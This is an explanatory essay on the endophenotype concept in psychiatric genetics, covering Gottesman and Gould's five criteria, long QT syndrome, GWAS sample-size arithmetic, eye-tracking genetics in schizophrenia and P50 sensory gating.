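# Endophenotypes in Psychiatric Genetics and How the Concept Fared

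## What an endophenotype is and what it promised

An endophenotype is a heritable trait, not visible to the unaided eye, that is associated with a disorder and appears more often in patients' unaffected relatives than in the general population. Researchers have proposed many for schizophrenia, including irregular eye movements when following a moving dot, a smaller than normal drop in the brain's electrical response when a click is repeated, and poor working memory. They expected such a trait to lie between a person's genes and the disorder and to involve fewer genes than the disorder does. Geneticists who could not find genes for schizophrenia itself might then find genes for the trait. The concept spread through psychiatry after *The Endophenotype Concept in Psychiatry* (Gottesman and Gould, 2003) gave it a rationale and a list of criteria.

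### Heritable disorders without known genes

By 2003, twin and family studies had shown that schizophrenia and several other psychiatric disorders are heritable, but the search for the genes responsible had gone badly.

A person's genotype is the DNA they carry, at one position or across the whole genome. Their phenotype is the set of characteristics that genotype and environment produce together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* gives size, shape, metabolic activity and patterns of movement as examples, and a psychiatric diagnosis is a phenotype too. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen drew the distinction in 1909. In self-fertilised lines of beans, he found that one genotype can produce a range of phenotypes and that different genotypes can produce the same phenotype. Both are true of schizophrenia, since two patients may have reached the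 same diagnosis through different genes, and only one of two identical twins may fall ill.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait among people in a given population that is due to genetic differences. It is about 80% for height. Heritability does not measure how many genes are involved. Height is polygenic, meaning that very many variants each have a small effect on it. Geneticists proposed a polygenic model of schizophrenia as early as 1967.

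Two methods dominated the search before 2003. In a linkage study, researchers look within families for a chromosome region that relatives inherit together with a trait. Parents pass on DNA in long blocks, so if nearly all the ill members of a large family carry the same block of chromosome 11, and the healthy members do not, that block probably contains a gene that contributes to the illness. The LOD score measures the strength of the evidence on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A score of 3 means that the family data are a thousand times more likely if the region and trait are inherited together than if they are inherited independently, and a negative score is evidence against linkage. The method works well when one gene has a large effect but poorly when many genes have small effects.

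In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose one gene in advance for its known biology, such as an effect on the brain chemical dopamine, and test whether one version of it is more common among patients. These studies did not need large families, but their results rarely replicated. van den Berg (2022), in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, describes two reviews from the period. In 2002, Hirschhorn and colleagues found that 6 of 166 reported associations studied at least three times had replicated consistently. Ioannidis and colleagues pooled 370 studies of 36 associations and found that the estimated effect was often larger in the first report than in later studies. Both reviews covered disease in general, so the problem was not limited to psychiatry.

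Both methods were eventually replaced by the genome-wide association study (GWAS), in which researchers test millions of variants without choosing a gene in advance. Most of these are common variants (SNPs), single positions in the DNA where a sizeable share of people carry a different letter. The protocol for *Genetic components of human pain sensitivity* follows the usual design. For each variant, the researchers regress the volunteers' pain scores on the number of copies of one letter that each volunteer carries, adjusting for age, sex and ancestry. A result counts only if its p value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, because with roughly a million independent tests, the ordinary threshold of 0.05 would produce some 50,000 false hits. The first psychiatric GWAS appeared in 2007, four years after Gottesman and Gould wrote, and early GWAS results were sparse even outside psychiatry. Around 2008, the variants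 known for height accounted for only about 5% of its heritability.

A geneticist can use GWAS results to compute a polygenic score, a count of the risk variants a person carries for a trait, each weighted by its estimated effect. A score for height adds up the person's height-raising variants. The same results yield a genetic correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how far the same variants influence two traits in the same direction. It should be near 1 for arm length and leg length, and near 0 for leg length and eye colour. Such correlations arise largely from pleiotropy, in which one variant influences two or more traits. *The Long QT Syndrome* (Vincent, 2002) describes an example involving the gene KCNQ1. The heart needs the gene's product to recover after each beat, and the inner ear needs it to make its fluid. Children with two defective copies are deaf from birth and prone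 to lethal heart rhythms.

### From grasshoppers to schizophrenia

The word "endophenotype" comes from insect biology. In a 1966 paper on chromosomes and geography, Bernard John and Kenneth Lewis argued that the distribution of grasshoppers depended on a feature not visible in their outward appearance, or exophenotype. They called this feature the endophenotype and described it as "not the obvious and external but the microscopic and internal". Gottesman and James Shields brought the term into psychiatry in 1972 and 1973, using it for internal phenotypes that a biochemical test or a microscope could reveal.

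Their 1972 book on schizophrenia ended with the hope of finding a trait that would separate people with schizophrenia from people with other psychoses, and that would also appear in every identical twin of a patient, ill or well. The second condition explains much of the appeal. Identical twins share their genotype, so a patient's well twin carries the same inherited risk but has no diagnosis to show it. A trait present in both twins would make that risk measurable.

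Little came of the proposal for almost three decades. Gottesman and Gould counted 16 entries for "endophenotype" in the medical database MEDLINE before 2000 and 62 from 2000 to 2002. Van den Berg attributes the revival to frustration that had built up over both the failed search for genes and psychiatry's diagnostic manual. Gottesman and Gould thought the search had failed partly because a diagnosis such as schizophrenia lumps together different conditions, so measuring something more elementary than behaviour should make genes easier to find.

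They drew the central assumption as a diagram, a scale from few genes to many, with simple phenotypes at the few-gene end and complex ones at the other. The caption described this relation as a theory. Nobody could test it at the time because researchers had confirmed hardly any genes for either kind of trait.

Gottesman and Gould wrote that an endophenotype would ideally depend on one gene, but that many would probably turn out to be polygenic. They claimed only that an endophenotype would involve fewer genes than the diagnosis, though perhaps still a good number.

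### The five criteria

Many laboratory measures differ between patients and healthy people for reasons unrelated to inherited risk. Gottesman and Gould therefore adapted four criteria from earlier work on genetic markers in psychiatry and added a fifth from a later proposal.

1. The trait accompanies the illness in the population. This rules out heritable traits with no connection to the illness, such as eye colour.
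2. The trait is heritable. This rules out differences that come wholly from the environment, for instance from a head injury. Gottesman and Gould kept the term "biological marker" for differences without a genetic basis.
3. The trait is largely independent of state, so that it is present whether or not the illness is active. This rules out signs of an acute episode, which disappear on recovery much as a fever does.
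4. Within families, the trait and the illness occur together. This rules out traits that correlate with the illness only because both are commoner in some part of the population, such as people of a particular ancestry.
5. Unaffected relatives have the trait more often than the general population does. This rules out consequences of the illness or its treatment, such as the side effects of antipsychotic drugs, because the relatives have had neither.

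The fourth and fifth criteria tie the trait to the illness but also require it in people who are well. A trait can meet both if it is most common in patients, less common in their healthy relatives and rarest among everyone else. We would expect this pattern if the trait reflects inherited risk, because relatives share only part of a patient's genotype.

Gottesman and Gould wrote in 2003 that few candidates had met every criterion. The review *Schizophrenia endophenotypes* (2026) still gives the same five criteria. *Endophenotype trait domains for advancing gene discovery in autism spectrum disorder* (2023) gives a version of the list that adds two more, that the trait should track the severity of the condition and that researchers should be able to measure it reliably.

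Neither list limits the number of genes that influence the trait or sets a minimum effect for any of them, so a trait could meet every criterion and still be as polygenic as schizophrenia. No criterion establishes that the trait helps cause the disorder, although Gottesman and Gould's definition places it on the pathway from genes to disease.

### Long QT syndrome

Gottesman and Gould drew on cardiology for evidence that the strategy could work. The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram, is the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to fire and recover electrically in each beat. It is normally a little over four tenths of a second after correction for heart rate. In inherited long QT syndrome, a mutation, usually in a gene for a potassium channel, slows the recovery. The heart can then beat so fast that it pumps no blood. The person faints without warning and, in a small minority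 of episodes, dies.

One mutated copy is enough to cause the common form, so each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting it. But according to Vincent, at least a third of carriers, and probably about half, never have symptoms. A linkage study that classifies family members by whether they have fainted will count these carriers as healthy. Because they have the mutated stretch of chromosome, they will then count as evidence against the region that holds the gene.

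An electrocardiogram identifies carriers of the long QT syndrome gene better than a history of fainting does. In 1992 Vincent and colleagues collected medical histories and electrocardiograms from 199 members of affected families, in a study summarised in Helmholtz Munich's entry on the disease. Linkage analysis showed that 83 of them carried the gene and 116 did not. Only 52 of the carriers had ever fainted, so classifying people by fainting would have missed 31 carriers and also misclassified any non-carriers who had fainted for other reasons. The corrected QT interval averaged 0.49 seconds in carriers and 0.42 in non-carriers, and a cut-off at 0.44 seconds misclassified 22 people, carriers and non-carriers combined.

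That is an improvement, but it still falls far short of separating the groups cleanly. A stricter cut-off, 0.47 seconds for males and 0.48 for females, produced no false positives but missed 40% of the male carriers and 20% of the female ones. Estimates of the share of carriers with a normal interval range from about 12%, in Vincent's review, to about 25%, in clinical guidance reproduced on FindZebra's *Long Qt Syndrome*. Vincent and colleagues concluded that doctors should diagnose the syndrome from DNA wherever possible. Although the measure could not classify every individual correctly, it was accurate enough across large families for geneticists to find the right stretches of chromosome.

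Researchers found several such stretches. In 1993 Curran, Atkinson and colleagues reported in *Locus heterogeneity of autosomal dominant long QT syndrome* that the syndrome had been linked to one region of chromosome 11 in seven unrelated families. In two other families a marker from the same region gave LOD scores of −2.64 and −5.54, or odds of roughly 440 to 1 and 350,000 to 1 against linkage. At least two genes could therefore cause the syndrome. By 2002 researchers had identified five, with more than 200 mutations between them, and most families had their own mutation. Researchers learned from the genes which channels were at fault, and could then study the disease in genetically altered mice and look for new drugs.

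Gottesman and Gould listed similar successes in other diseases, including excess iron in the blood for haemochromatosis and intestinal polyps for a hereditary bowel disorder. In each case, mutations in a single gene have a large effect on the measured trait within a family. In the general population, many parts of the genome influence the QT interval. *Genomic and pleiotropic analyses of resting QT interval identifies novel loci* describes a GWAS of 52,107 people from that population, in which 39 regions passed the genome-wide threshold. Researchers could trace the long QT families' abnormal heart readings to single genes because each family carried one mutation with an effect large enough to detect despite this other variation. In 2003, nobody knew whether the typical family with schizophrenia carried anything comparable, and the polygenic model suggested that it did not.

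### Genes, mechanisms and classification

Gottesman and Gould expected endophenotypes to bring three benefits, and the first and most prominent was easier gene finding. They could offer little psychiatric evidence for it. In one of their examples, Gasperoni and colleagues gave four neuropsychological tests to Finnish fraternal twin pairs in which one twin had schizophrenia. Only the scores on visual working memory showed linkage to a region of chromosome 1 (p = 0.007). Earlier linkage studies of schizophrenia had pointed to the same region, which made the finding more interesting than its p value alone would suggest. Gottesman and Gould asked for a replication in a larger group.

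A second benefit was insight into mechanism. Knowing that a gene raises the risk of schizophrenia doesn't explain how it affects the brain to produce hallucinations. An endophenotype was supposed to mark an intermediate step, close enough to the biology for experimenters to study. For example, if a gene impairs the brain's ability to dampen its response to repeated sounds, a pharmacologist can look for a drug that restores that ability.

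The third concerned diagnosis and animal models. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (*DSM*), the standard American handbook, defines disorders by their symptoms, and patients with the same diagnosis can differ widely. Van den Berg cites a 1990 critique by Frances and colleagues, who counted 93 ways to qualify for borderline personality disorder and noted that two people could qualify for schizotypal personality disorder without sharing a single criterion. Gottesman and Gould compared this with general medicine. Patients with diabetes and patients with high blood pressure may both complain of tiredness, but doctors can tell them apart with a glucose test and a blood pressure cuff. Laboratory measures might divide psychiatric patients in a similar way.

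Endophenotypes also appealed to researchers who wanted to model psychiatric disorders in animals. In the 1960s several groups separated infant monkeys from their mothers. The monkeys became withdrawn and inactive, much like depressed people, and in 1969 McKinney and Bunney took this as a sign that an animal model of depression was feasible. But if two patients with depression need not share any symptoms, it is hard to decide what the animal should resemble, and guilt and suicidal thoughts cannot be studied in animals at all. A reflex is easier to study. A weak sound just before a loud one normally reduces the startle response to the loud one, and the reduction is smaller in patients with schizophrenia. Rodents show the same reflex, so an experimenter can alter a gene or give a drug and measure the result. However, the abnormality also occurs in obsessive-compulsive disorder and Huntington's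 disease, which makes it a doubtful guide to diagnosis.

These benefits do not depend on one another. A trait influenced by thousands of genes could still help explain how a disorder develops, provided that it contributes to the disorder and is not just a sign of shared risk. It could also help sort patients, whatever its genetics, if it can be measured reliably. Its usefulness for finding genes, however, depends on how large the individual genetic effects are.

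### Effect size and the number of people needed

The variance explained, which is the share of a trait's variation between people that one variant accounts for, determines how many people a GWAS needs. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect, and *Age-related late-onset disease heritability patterns and implications for genome-wide association studies* gives 80% as the conventional target.

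The calculation is short. Write *n* for the number of people and *R*² for the variance explained. The strength of the expected signal, which statisticians call the non-centrality parameter, is

λ = *n* × *R*² / (1 − *R*²),

the form used in an electroencephalography study, *Genome-Wide Scan for Five Brain Oscillatory Phenotypes Identifies a New QTL*. For a real variant, the test statistic varies from study to study around an average of √λ, with a standard deviation of 1. To pass the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ it must exceed 5.45, a value that the power formula in *Leveraging large-scale biobank EHRs to enhance pharmacogenetics of cardiometabolic disease medications* (2025) also contains. For it to do so in 80% of studies, √λ has to lie a further 0.84 above that, at 6.29. Squaring 6.29 gives about 40. For small effects 1 − *R*² is close to 1, which leaves a simple rule:

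*n* ≈ 40 / *R*².

A published calculation agrees with the rule. *Treatment- and population-specific genetic risk factors for anti-drug antibodies against interferon-beta* reports that a GWAS of antibodies against this drug would need 2,000 patients for 80% power to detect a variant explaining 1.96% of the variance. The rule gives 2,041 patients for the same variant.

Suppose that genetic differences account for half of the variance in a trait and that all the variants involved have equal effects. Each variant then explains that half divided by the number of variants. Real effects are unequal, but the example shows how quickly the demands grow as the number of variants rises.

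| Variants sharing half the variance | Variance explained by each | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | about 4,000 |
| 500 | 0.1% | about 40,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | about 400,000 |

If schizophrenia resembled the bottom row and an endophenotype the top one, a study of the endophenotype would need a hundredth as many people. If both resembled the bottom row, it would need just as many people and cost far more. Researchers can take a diagnosis from existing medical records, but they have to bring each person into a laboratory to measure a brain response or an eye movement.

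Measurement error increases the sample size needed, which is one reason to include reliability among the criteria. If half of the variance in a set of scores is noise, a variant that explains 1% of the underlying trait explains only 0.5% of the scores, and the required sample doubles to about 8,000. With 400 participants, a genome-wide search has 80% power only for variants that explain at least about 9% of the variance.

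## Smooth pursuit eye tracking in schizophrenia

Poor eye tracking is one of the oldest proposed endophenotypes. Researchers first linked it to schizophrenia in 1908, and two family studies published in 1988 and 1992 attributed much of it to a single gene. Eye tracking is therefore an early test of the idea that a laboratory trait has simpler genetics than the disorder.

### The pursuit and antisaccade tasks

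In the pursuit task, a person keeps their head still and follows a small dot that slides back and forth across a screen. Two kinds of eye movement keep the dot on the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. Smooth pursuit is a slow movement that matches the speed of the dot. A saccade is a jump of the gaze to a new place, at up to 900 degrees per second.

Levy, Sereno and colleagues (2010), in *Eye Tracking Dysfunction in Schizophrenia*, divide pursuit of a moving dot into two phases. During initiation, which lasts about a tenth of a second, signals from the retina have not had time to correct the movement, so the eye's acceleration depends on the person's first estimate of the dot's speed. During maintenance, the person can also use feedback about errors and predict where the dot will go next. To study initiation alone, researchers make the dot jump to one side and then slide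 back through the centre in less than 200 milliseconds, which is too soon for a saccade, so the eye starts with smooth movement.

The usual measure of maintenance is gain, the speed of the eye divided by the speed of the dot, so a gain of 1 is a perfect match. *Genome-wide association studies of smooth pursuit and antisaccade eye movements* (Lencer, Mills and colleagues, 2017) reported an average gain of 0.86 in patients with psychotic disorders and 0.93 in healthy people for a dot moving at 18.7 degrees per second. At those gains, a patient's gaze falls behind the dot by about 2.6 degrees every second and a healthy person's by about 1.3. People make up the distance with catch-up saccades, which appear on a recording as small steps in an otherwise smooth curve.

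Early researchers often rated the whole recording by eye as normal or abnormal. Such global ratings separate patients from healthy people better than most specific measures, but they don't show what has gone wrong. Low gain with many catch-up saccades suggests a fault in pursuit itself, for which the saccades compensate. Normal gain with stray saccades suggests poor control of saccades.

Pursuit also depends on several abilities, which is some reason to doubt that the trait is elementary. In experiments that Levy and colleagues review, patients needed more contrast than controls to tell a pattern moving at 11 degrees per second from one moving at 9, but not to tell 15 from 5. Among 15 patients, those who were worse at this also tended to have eyes that accelerated more slowly at the start of pursuit (r = 0.70). According to *Eye movement dysfunction* (2020), an evidence summary from Neuroscience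 Research Australia (NeuRA), the circuit for pursuit runs from the visual cortex to the brainstem, so a poor score may reveal little about the nature of the fault.

The main companion measure is the antisaccade task. A target appears suddenly to one side, and the person must look the other way. Looking towards the target is an error. In the study by Lencer and colleagues, patients made errors on 39% of trials and healthy people on 18.5%. Patients do about as well as healthy people when simply told to look at the target, so the errors reflect difficulty suppressing a reflex rather than difficulty moving the eyes. *Eye-movements deficits in schizophrenia* (Orsoni, Dal Col and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies and found small differences on saccade measures, except for the number of correct antisaccades.

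### Findings in patients and their relatives

The psychiatrist Allen Diefendorf conducted the 1908 study with Raymond Dodge, an experimental psychologist who had developed a way to record eye movements photographically. They chose simple eye movements because everyone practises them all day, so an unfamiliar task would not put patients at a disadvantage. They compared healthy people with patients who had dementia praecox (now schizophrenia), manic-depressive psychosis, epilepsy and other conditions. Poor pursuit was so characteristic of patients with dementia praecox that they called it "praecox pursuit".

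Only two studies followed this up in the next six decades. Both confirmed the impairment but suggested that it came and went with the patients' clinical state. Under Gottesman and Gould's third criterion, that would count against it as an endophenotype. Barbiturates turned out to explain the fluctuation. Doctors gave them to agitated patients and stopped when the patients improved, and later research showed that these drugs impair pursuit.

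Philip Holzman and colleagues, unaware of the 1908 study, rediscovered the impairment by accident in 1973 and 1974 while studying the sense of balance in schizophrenia. The standard balance tests include a pursuit task. The patients had normal balance reflexes but impaired pursuit, and their healthy close relatives had impaired pursuit too. Neither the illness nor its treatment could explain the impairment in healthy relatives. Other groups published more than 80 replications in patients within 20 years, and twin studies suggested that the trait was heritable.

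Estimates published by 2003 put the rate of poor tracking at 40–80% in people with schizophrenia, 25–45% in their first-degree relatives (parents, siblings and children) and under 10% in healthy people. *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia are associated with oculomotor endophenotypes* (Coors, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the rate of schizophrenia itself among patients' relatives as only about 9%, so relatives were several times more likely to track poorly than to have the illness. Researchers inferred that tracking could reveal risk genes in people who never develop schizophrenia, much as a long QT interval on an electrocardiogram reveals mutation carriers who never faint.

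Two meta-analyses from 2008, both summarised by NeuRA, give a more modest picture. Their effect sizes are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation. O'Driscoll and Callahan found lower maintenance gain in patients (*d* = 0.87, 42 studies). Calkins and colleagues found that relatives had lower maintenance gain (*d* = 0.42, 26 studies, 2,247 people) and made more antisaccade errors (*d* = 0.46, 25 studies). If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen patient will have lower gain than a randomly chosen healthy person about 73% of the time. For a relative the figure is 62%, where 50% would mean no difference.

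Some parts of the impairment did not appear in patients' relatives. Patients made more catch-up saccades than healthy people (*d* = 0.47), but relatives did not (*d* = 0.02).

The antisaccade result also depends on whom researchers exclude. If they drop healthy volunteers with any psychiatric history but keep relatives with one, the relatives will look worse for reasons that may be unrelated to schizophrenia genes. The meta-analysis *Antisaccade performance in biological relatives of schizophrenia patients* (2004) found only small differences when the same exclusion criteria applied to both groups, which would make the task a poor way to identify gene carriers. But *Antisaccade performance is impaired in medically and psychiatrically healthy biological relatives* reports a deficit even in healthy relatives. The two results are compatible if the deficit is real but small.

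### The single-gene models

In *A Single Dominant Gene Can Account for Eye Tracking Dysfunctions and Schizophrenia*, Holzman, Kringlen and colleagues (1988) recorded the eye movements of twins' children. In some pairs, only one twin had schizophrenia. If the twins are identical, the children of both should have the same inherited risk, but the well twin's children have not grown up with an ill parent.

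Holzman and colleagues concluded that poor tracking and at least some schizophrenia could both be expressions of one underlying trait, transmitted by a single dominant gene. On this account, the gene often causes poor tracking and less often schizophrenia. They put the rate of poor tracking at 45% of patients' first-degree relatives, close to the 50% expected for a dominant gene.

Four years later, *Smooth pursuit ocular motor dysfunction in schizophrenia* pooled data from Minneapolis, New York and Vancouver on 92 patients, 171 comparison subjects and 146 relatives from 65 of the patients' families. It measured tracking by root mean square error, which reflects the distance between eye and target over the whole recording. The best model combined a polygenic contribution with one major gene that explained about two-thirds of the variance in tracking. The paper proposed eye tracking as a possible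 test for carriers of the gene.

Neither study examined DNA. The 1992 analysis used segregation analysis, which finds the pattern of inheritance that would make the observed family scores most probable. A single-gene model assumes that the gene has two versions, giving three possible genotypes, each with its own average score. A parent passes on each of their two copies with a probability of one half. The analyst finds the averages and the gene frequency that best fit the data. A polygenic model has no such groups. Scores vary continuously, and relatives resemble each other according to the share of genes they have in common. A mixed model, like the one selected in 1992, combines a single-gene effect with a polygenic one.

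A good fit shows only that one model did better than the others tested. Much of the evidence for a major gene comes from the shape of the distribution, because a gene with a large effect creates a separate cluster or a long tail of poor scores. But a long tail can also arise without a major gene. Root mean square error cannot fall below zero but has no obvious upper limit, so a few inattentive people can stretch the distribution. The 1992 sample also had only about two relatives per family, which provides little information about how the trait passes between generations.

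The rates in patients and relatives do not require a major gene either. Suppose that tracking scores follow a bell curve and that 8% of healthy people fall beyond the cut-off for "abnormal". O'Driscoll and Callahan found a difference of 1.55 standard deviations between patients and controls on global ratings. Shifting the patients' curve by that amount puts 56% of them beyond the cut-off. If the whole shift is inherited through many small effects, first-degree relatives will have half of it, which puts 26% of them beyond the cut-off. All three figures are within the ranges reported in 2003, although the one for relatives is near the bottom of its range and depends on the assumption that illness and medication contribute nothing to the patients' scores.

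If a major gene affects smooth pursuit, linkage studies should also be able to locate it. Early studies cited by Lencer and colleagues traced maintenance gain to a region on the short arm of chromosome 6 (6p21–23). The finding still needed replication in 2003, and Lencer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it lacked confirmation. In the meantime, researchers had tested whether candidate genes for schizophrenia were associated with eye movements, but Coors and colleagues describe the results as limited and inconsistent.

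### Genome-wide results

If one common variant explained two-thirds of the variance in eye tracking, a GWAS would need only about 20 people to detect it, according to the power formula given earlier. Lencer and colleagues ran a GWAS on 849 people from B-SNIP, an American consortium that studies psychotic disorders. Of these, 591 had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder with psychosis, and 258 were healthy. The researchers tested about 4.4 million variants for association with pursuit acceleration, maintenance gain and antisaccade errors, using a significance threshold of 1 × 10⁻⁸, which is stricter than usual. A sample of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explains 5% of the variance.

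No variant passed the significance threshold for maintenance gain, the measure used in the earlier linkage work. The closest, in the gene *SH3GL2* (p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁸), would have passed the conventional threshold. This result makes a common variant with a very large effect on gain implausible. It does not exclude a gene in which different families have different rare mutations, as in long QT syndrome, because a GWAS detects those poorly. Linkage studies can find such genes, but they had not produced a confirmed region either.

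Several variants did pass the significance threshold for the acceleration of the eye at the start of pursuit. The strongest association in the whole sample was with a variant in the gene *IPO8* (p = 7.8 × 10⁻¹¹). Lencer and colleagues point out that most of these associations involve low-frequency variants, mainly in the 300 participants of African ancestry, and that the findings need replication. The study included variants with a frequency as low as 1%. At that frequency, 300 people carry about six copies between them, so one or two extreme scores can produce a very small p value.

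The published tables give another reason for caution. *IPO8* and another hit, *PCDH12*, are on different chromosomes but have identical p values, 1.61 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the participants of African ancestry and 7.60 × 10⁻¹² in the patients within that group. The most likely explanation is that the same few people carry both variants. If so, the two hits are one signal, and the data cannot show which variant, if either, is responsible.

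One association with acceleration that fell just short of significance, near the gene *NRSN1*, lies within the region of chromosome 6 identified in earlier linkage studies. However, it appeared only in the participants of African ancestry, and the linkage findings were for maintenance gain, not acceleration.

A second GWAS did not implicate the same genes. Kikuchi, Miura and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide Association Analysis of Eye Movement Dysfunction in Schizophrenia*, tested 60 Japanese patients and 166 healthy people on a different pursuit measure, the accuracy of eye position while following a fast, looping target. The main signal was on chromosome 1, near the gene *THEM4*. A study of 226 people has 80% power only for variants that explain about 15% or more of the variance. Any smaller effect that passes the threshold will look much larger than it is, so these hits need replication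 as well.

The antisaccade results are just as scattered. Lencer and colleagues found one significant variant, on chromosome 7, again only in participants of African ancestry. Earlier, a twin study had pointed to chromosome 2 and a family linkage study to chromosome 3. Lencer and colleagues concluded that the antisaccade error rate may be a complex polygenic trait.

Coors and colleagues instead asked whether people with more of the known risk variants for schizophrenia have worse eye movements. This approach can work even if no single variant has a detectable effect. They tested 2,956 people aged 30 to 95 from the Rhineland Study, a population study in Bonn, after excluding anyone diagnosed with schizophrenia or psychosis. They calculated three main polygenic scores. The first used the 145 variants that had reached genome-wide significance for schizophrenia, and the other two added variants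 with weaker evidence (p below 0.01 or 0.05).

Higher scores were associated with more antisaccade errors for all three versions. As Coors and colleagues had predicted, the scores were not associated with performance when people simply had to look at the target. Two additional scores, calculated as a check, were not significantly associated with antisaccade errors, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. The direction of the association agrees with the family studies, but the result is not especially robust.

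The results were worse for pursuit, where only one of the three main scores was associated with gain. That association was in the wrong direction, since people at higher genetic risk tracked the target slightly better. One of the two additional scores showed the same pattern. Coors and colleagues suggest that risk variants might be advantageous in people who stay well, or that the finding is a false positive. A false positive seems more likely, given that there was no association at the middle of the three thresholds. No score was associated with the number of saccades during pursuit.

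The polygenic scores explained at most 0.22% of the variance in any eye movement measure, a correlation of about 0.05. The effects were this small partly because the scores capture only a fraction of the genetic risk for schizophrenia. The sample may also have lacked people at the highest risk, because many of them would have fallen ill before 30. But these limits apply equally to antisaccades and pursuit, so they don't explain why pursuit, the more famous measure, performed worse. One possible explanation is that low gain partly reflects being ill. In earlier B-SNIP work, which Lencer and colleagues summarise, both patients and relatives were impaired at the start of pursuit, but mostly patients had trouble maintaining it.

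### Pursuit as a marker of psychosis

In small studies, smooth pursuit has looked impressive as a way to identify people with psychosis, a use that does not depend on simple genetics. *Assessing Smooth Pursuit Eye Movements Using Eye-Tracking Technology in Patients with Schizophrenia* (Contreras-Chávez, Arce-Guevara and colleagues, 2025) reported about 90% accuracy for a classifier trained on the gaze paths of nine patients and nine healthy people. That is roughly 16 of 18 people, a sample so small that the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 99%. The study also excluded people who could not complete the task or whose gaze the equipment could not follow reliably.

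Larger samples give lower classification accuracy. In *Evidence from comprehensive independent validation studies for smooth pursuit dysfunction*, Meyhoefer, Sprenger and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 674 patients with psychotic disorders and 305 healthy people, using gain, acceleration and reaction time from a five-minute test. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of patients and the percentage of healthy people it classified correctly, was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. That score came from people in the original sample whose data were not used in training, and the classifier did about as well in two of three outside samples.

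| Sample | Patients classified correctly | Healthy people classified correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original B-SNIP sample | 53% | 75% | 64% |
| Second B-SNIP sample | 56% | 74% | 65% |
| Bipolar disorder with psychosis | 68% | 63% | 66% |
| German psychosis sample | 43% | 74% | 58% |

This signal is real and has replicated far better than any of the genetic findings, but it is too weak for diagnosis. If half of the people tested have psychosis, a positive result raises the probability of psychosis from 50% to about 69%. More data of the same kind would probably not help much. Training on half of the original sample gave a balanced accuracy of 62%, and training on both B-SNIP samples together gave 66%.

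Measuring other eye movements as well may identify schizophrenia more accurately than smooth pursuit alone. Meyhoefer and colleagues describe a model by St Clair and colleagues that used 98 measures from about 15 minutes of testing, including free viewing of pictures and steady fixation. Its balanced accuracy for schizophrenia was 73% and 75% in two validation sets, but the larger set had only 60 patients with the disorder.

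The 2024 classifier seems to respond to psychosis more than to mental illness in general. It classified 81% of people with major depression but no psychosis as healthy. The evidence from bipolar disorder is weaker, and that sample included only 33 patients without psychosis. The classifier labelled 39% of them as psychotic, compared with 37% of healthy people and 68% of bipolar patients with psychosis.

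A test would be most useful early in the illness, when doctors are least sure of the diagnosis. Meyhoefer and colleagues had a small sample of people at this stage, and the classifier identified only 2 of 11 with recent-onset psychosis. It also flagged 8 of 19 people whom clinicians considered at high risk of developing psychosis, but without follow-up data the researchers could not tell whether those eight were the ones who later became ill.

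## P50 gating, the CHRNA7 gene and the alpha-7 drugs

Research on P50 gating took the endophenotype strategy further than research on eye tracking did. In 1997 a group led by Robert Freedman at the University of Colorado traced a weakness in the brain's filtering of repeated sounds to a stretch of chromosome 15 that contains the gene for a receptor that responds to nicotine. Drug developers later tested compounds acting on this receptor in more than 2,500 patients with schizophrenia.

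### The paired-click test

In a P50 test, a person wearing scalp electrodes hears two identical clicks half a second apart. An electroencephalogram (EEG) shows a positive wave, the P50, about 50 milliseconds after each click. In healthy people the second wave is usually much smaller than the first. The P50 is only a few microvolts high, and the brain's other electrical activity easily hides it, so researchers play many pairs of clicks and average the recordings.

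The score is the height of the second wave divided by the height of the first. If the waves measure 4.0 and 1.2 microvolts, the ratio is 0.30, so the brain has suppressed 70% of its response. If the second wave measures 3.2 microvolts instead, the ratio is 0.80 and the brain has suppressed only 20%, so a high ratio indicates impairment. Researchers call this suppression sensory gating and link its failure to patients' reports that they cannot filter out what is going on around them.

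Small errors can change the ratio a great deal. Suppose a healthy person's true responses are 2.0 and 0.8 microvolts, a ratio of 0.40. If leftover noise takes 0.4 microvolts off the first wave and adds 0.4 to the second, the recorded ratio is 0.75. A weak first response also raises the ratio. Someone with waves of 2.0 and 1.2 microvolts has a ratio of 0.60, twice that of someone with waves of 4.0 and 1.2, although both respond equally to the second click.

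Patients nonetheless differ from healthy people by a wide margin on average. A 2004 meta-analysis by Bramon and colleagues estimated the difference in the ratio at about 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 for pursuit gain. Estimates of the ratio difference vary between laboratories, and the Colorado group has tended to report larger differences than others. Several studies have also found weak gating in patients' unaffected parents, siblings and children.

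In 2006 Hall and colleagues tested 40 pairs of identical twins and 30 pairs of fraternal twins. They estimated that the ratio had a heritability of 68% and a reliability (the correlation between two sessions) of 0.66. These figures cannot both be exactly right, because random error is not heritable, so a score's heritability cannot exceed its reliability. With so few twins, both estimates are rough. Some other laboratories have found much less agreement between sessions. Even a reliability of 0.66 would increase the number of people needed for a GWAS by about half.

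### The 1997 linkage

Weak gating, like poor eye tracking, seemed to run in families as though a single dominant gene caused it. The Colorado group tested this idea with DNA from nine European American families, each with several ill members. Freedman, Leonard and colleagues (2001) report in *Linkage Disequilibrium for Schizophrenia at the Chromosome 15q13-14 Locus* that a marker on the long arm of chromosome 15 had a LOD score of 5.3 for the gating deficit, or odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favour of linkage. The score for schizophrenia was only 1.3, or about 20 to 1, well short of the usual threshold of 3.

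The endophenotype strategy predicted this result, and Gottesman and Gould cited it in 2003. Freedman and colleagues argued that the two scores differed because nearly everyone who inherits the variant has weak gating, but far fewer develop schizophrenia, which also has other causes.

But the high score depends on how researchers classified each relative's gating, as normal or abnormal, and on the pattern of inheritance they assumed, as well as on the DNA. With a noisy ratio and only nine families, misclassifying a few relatives could change the score considerably.

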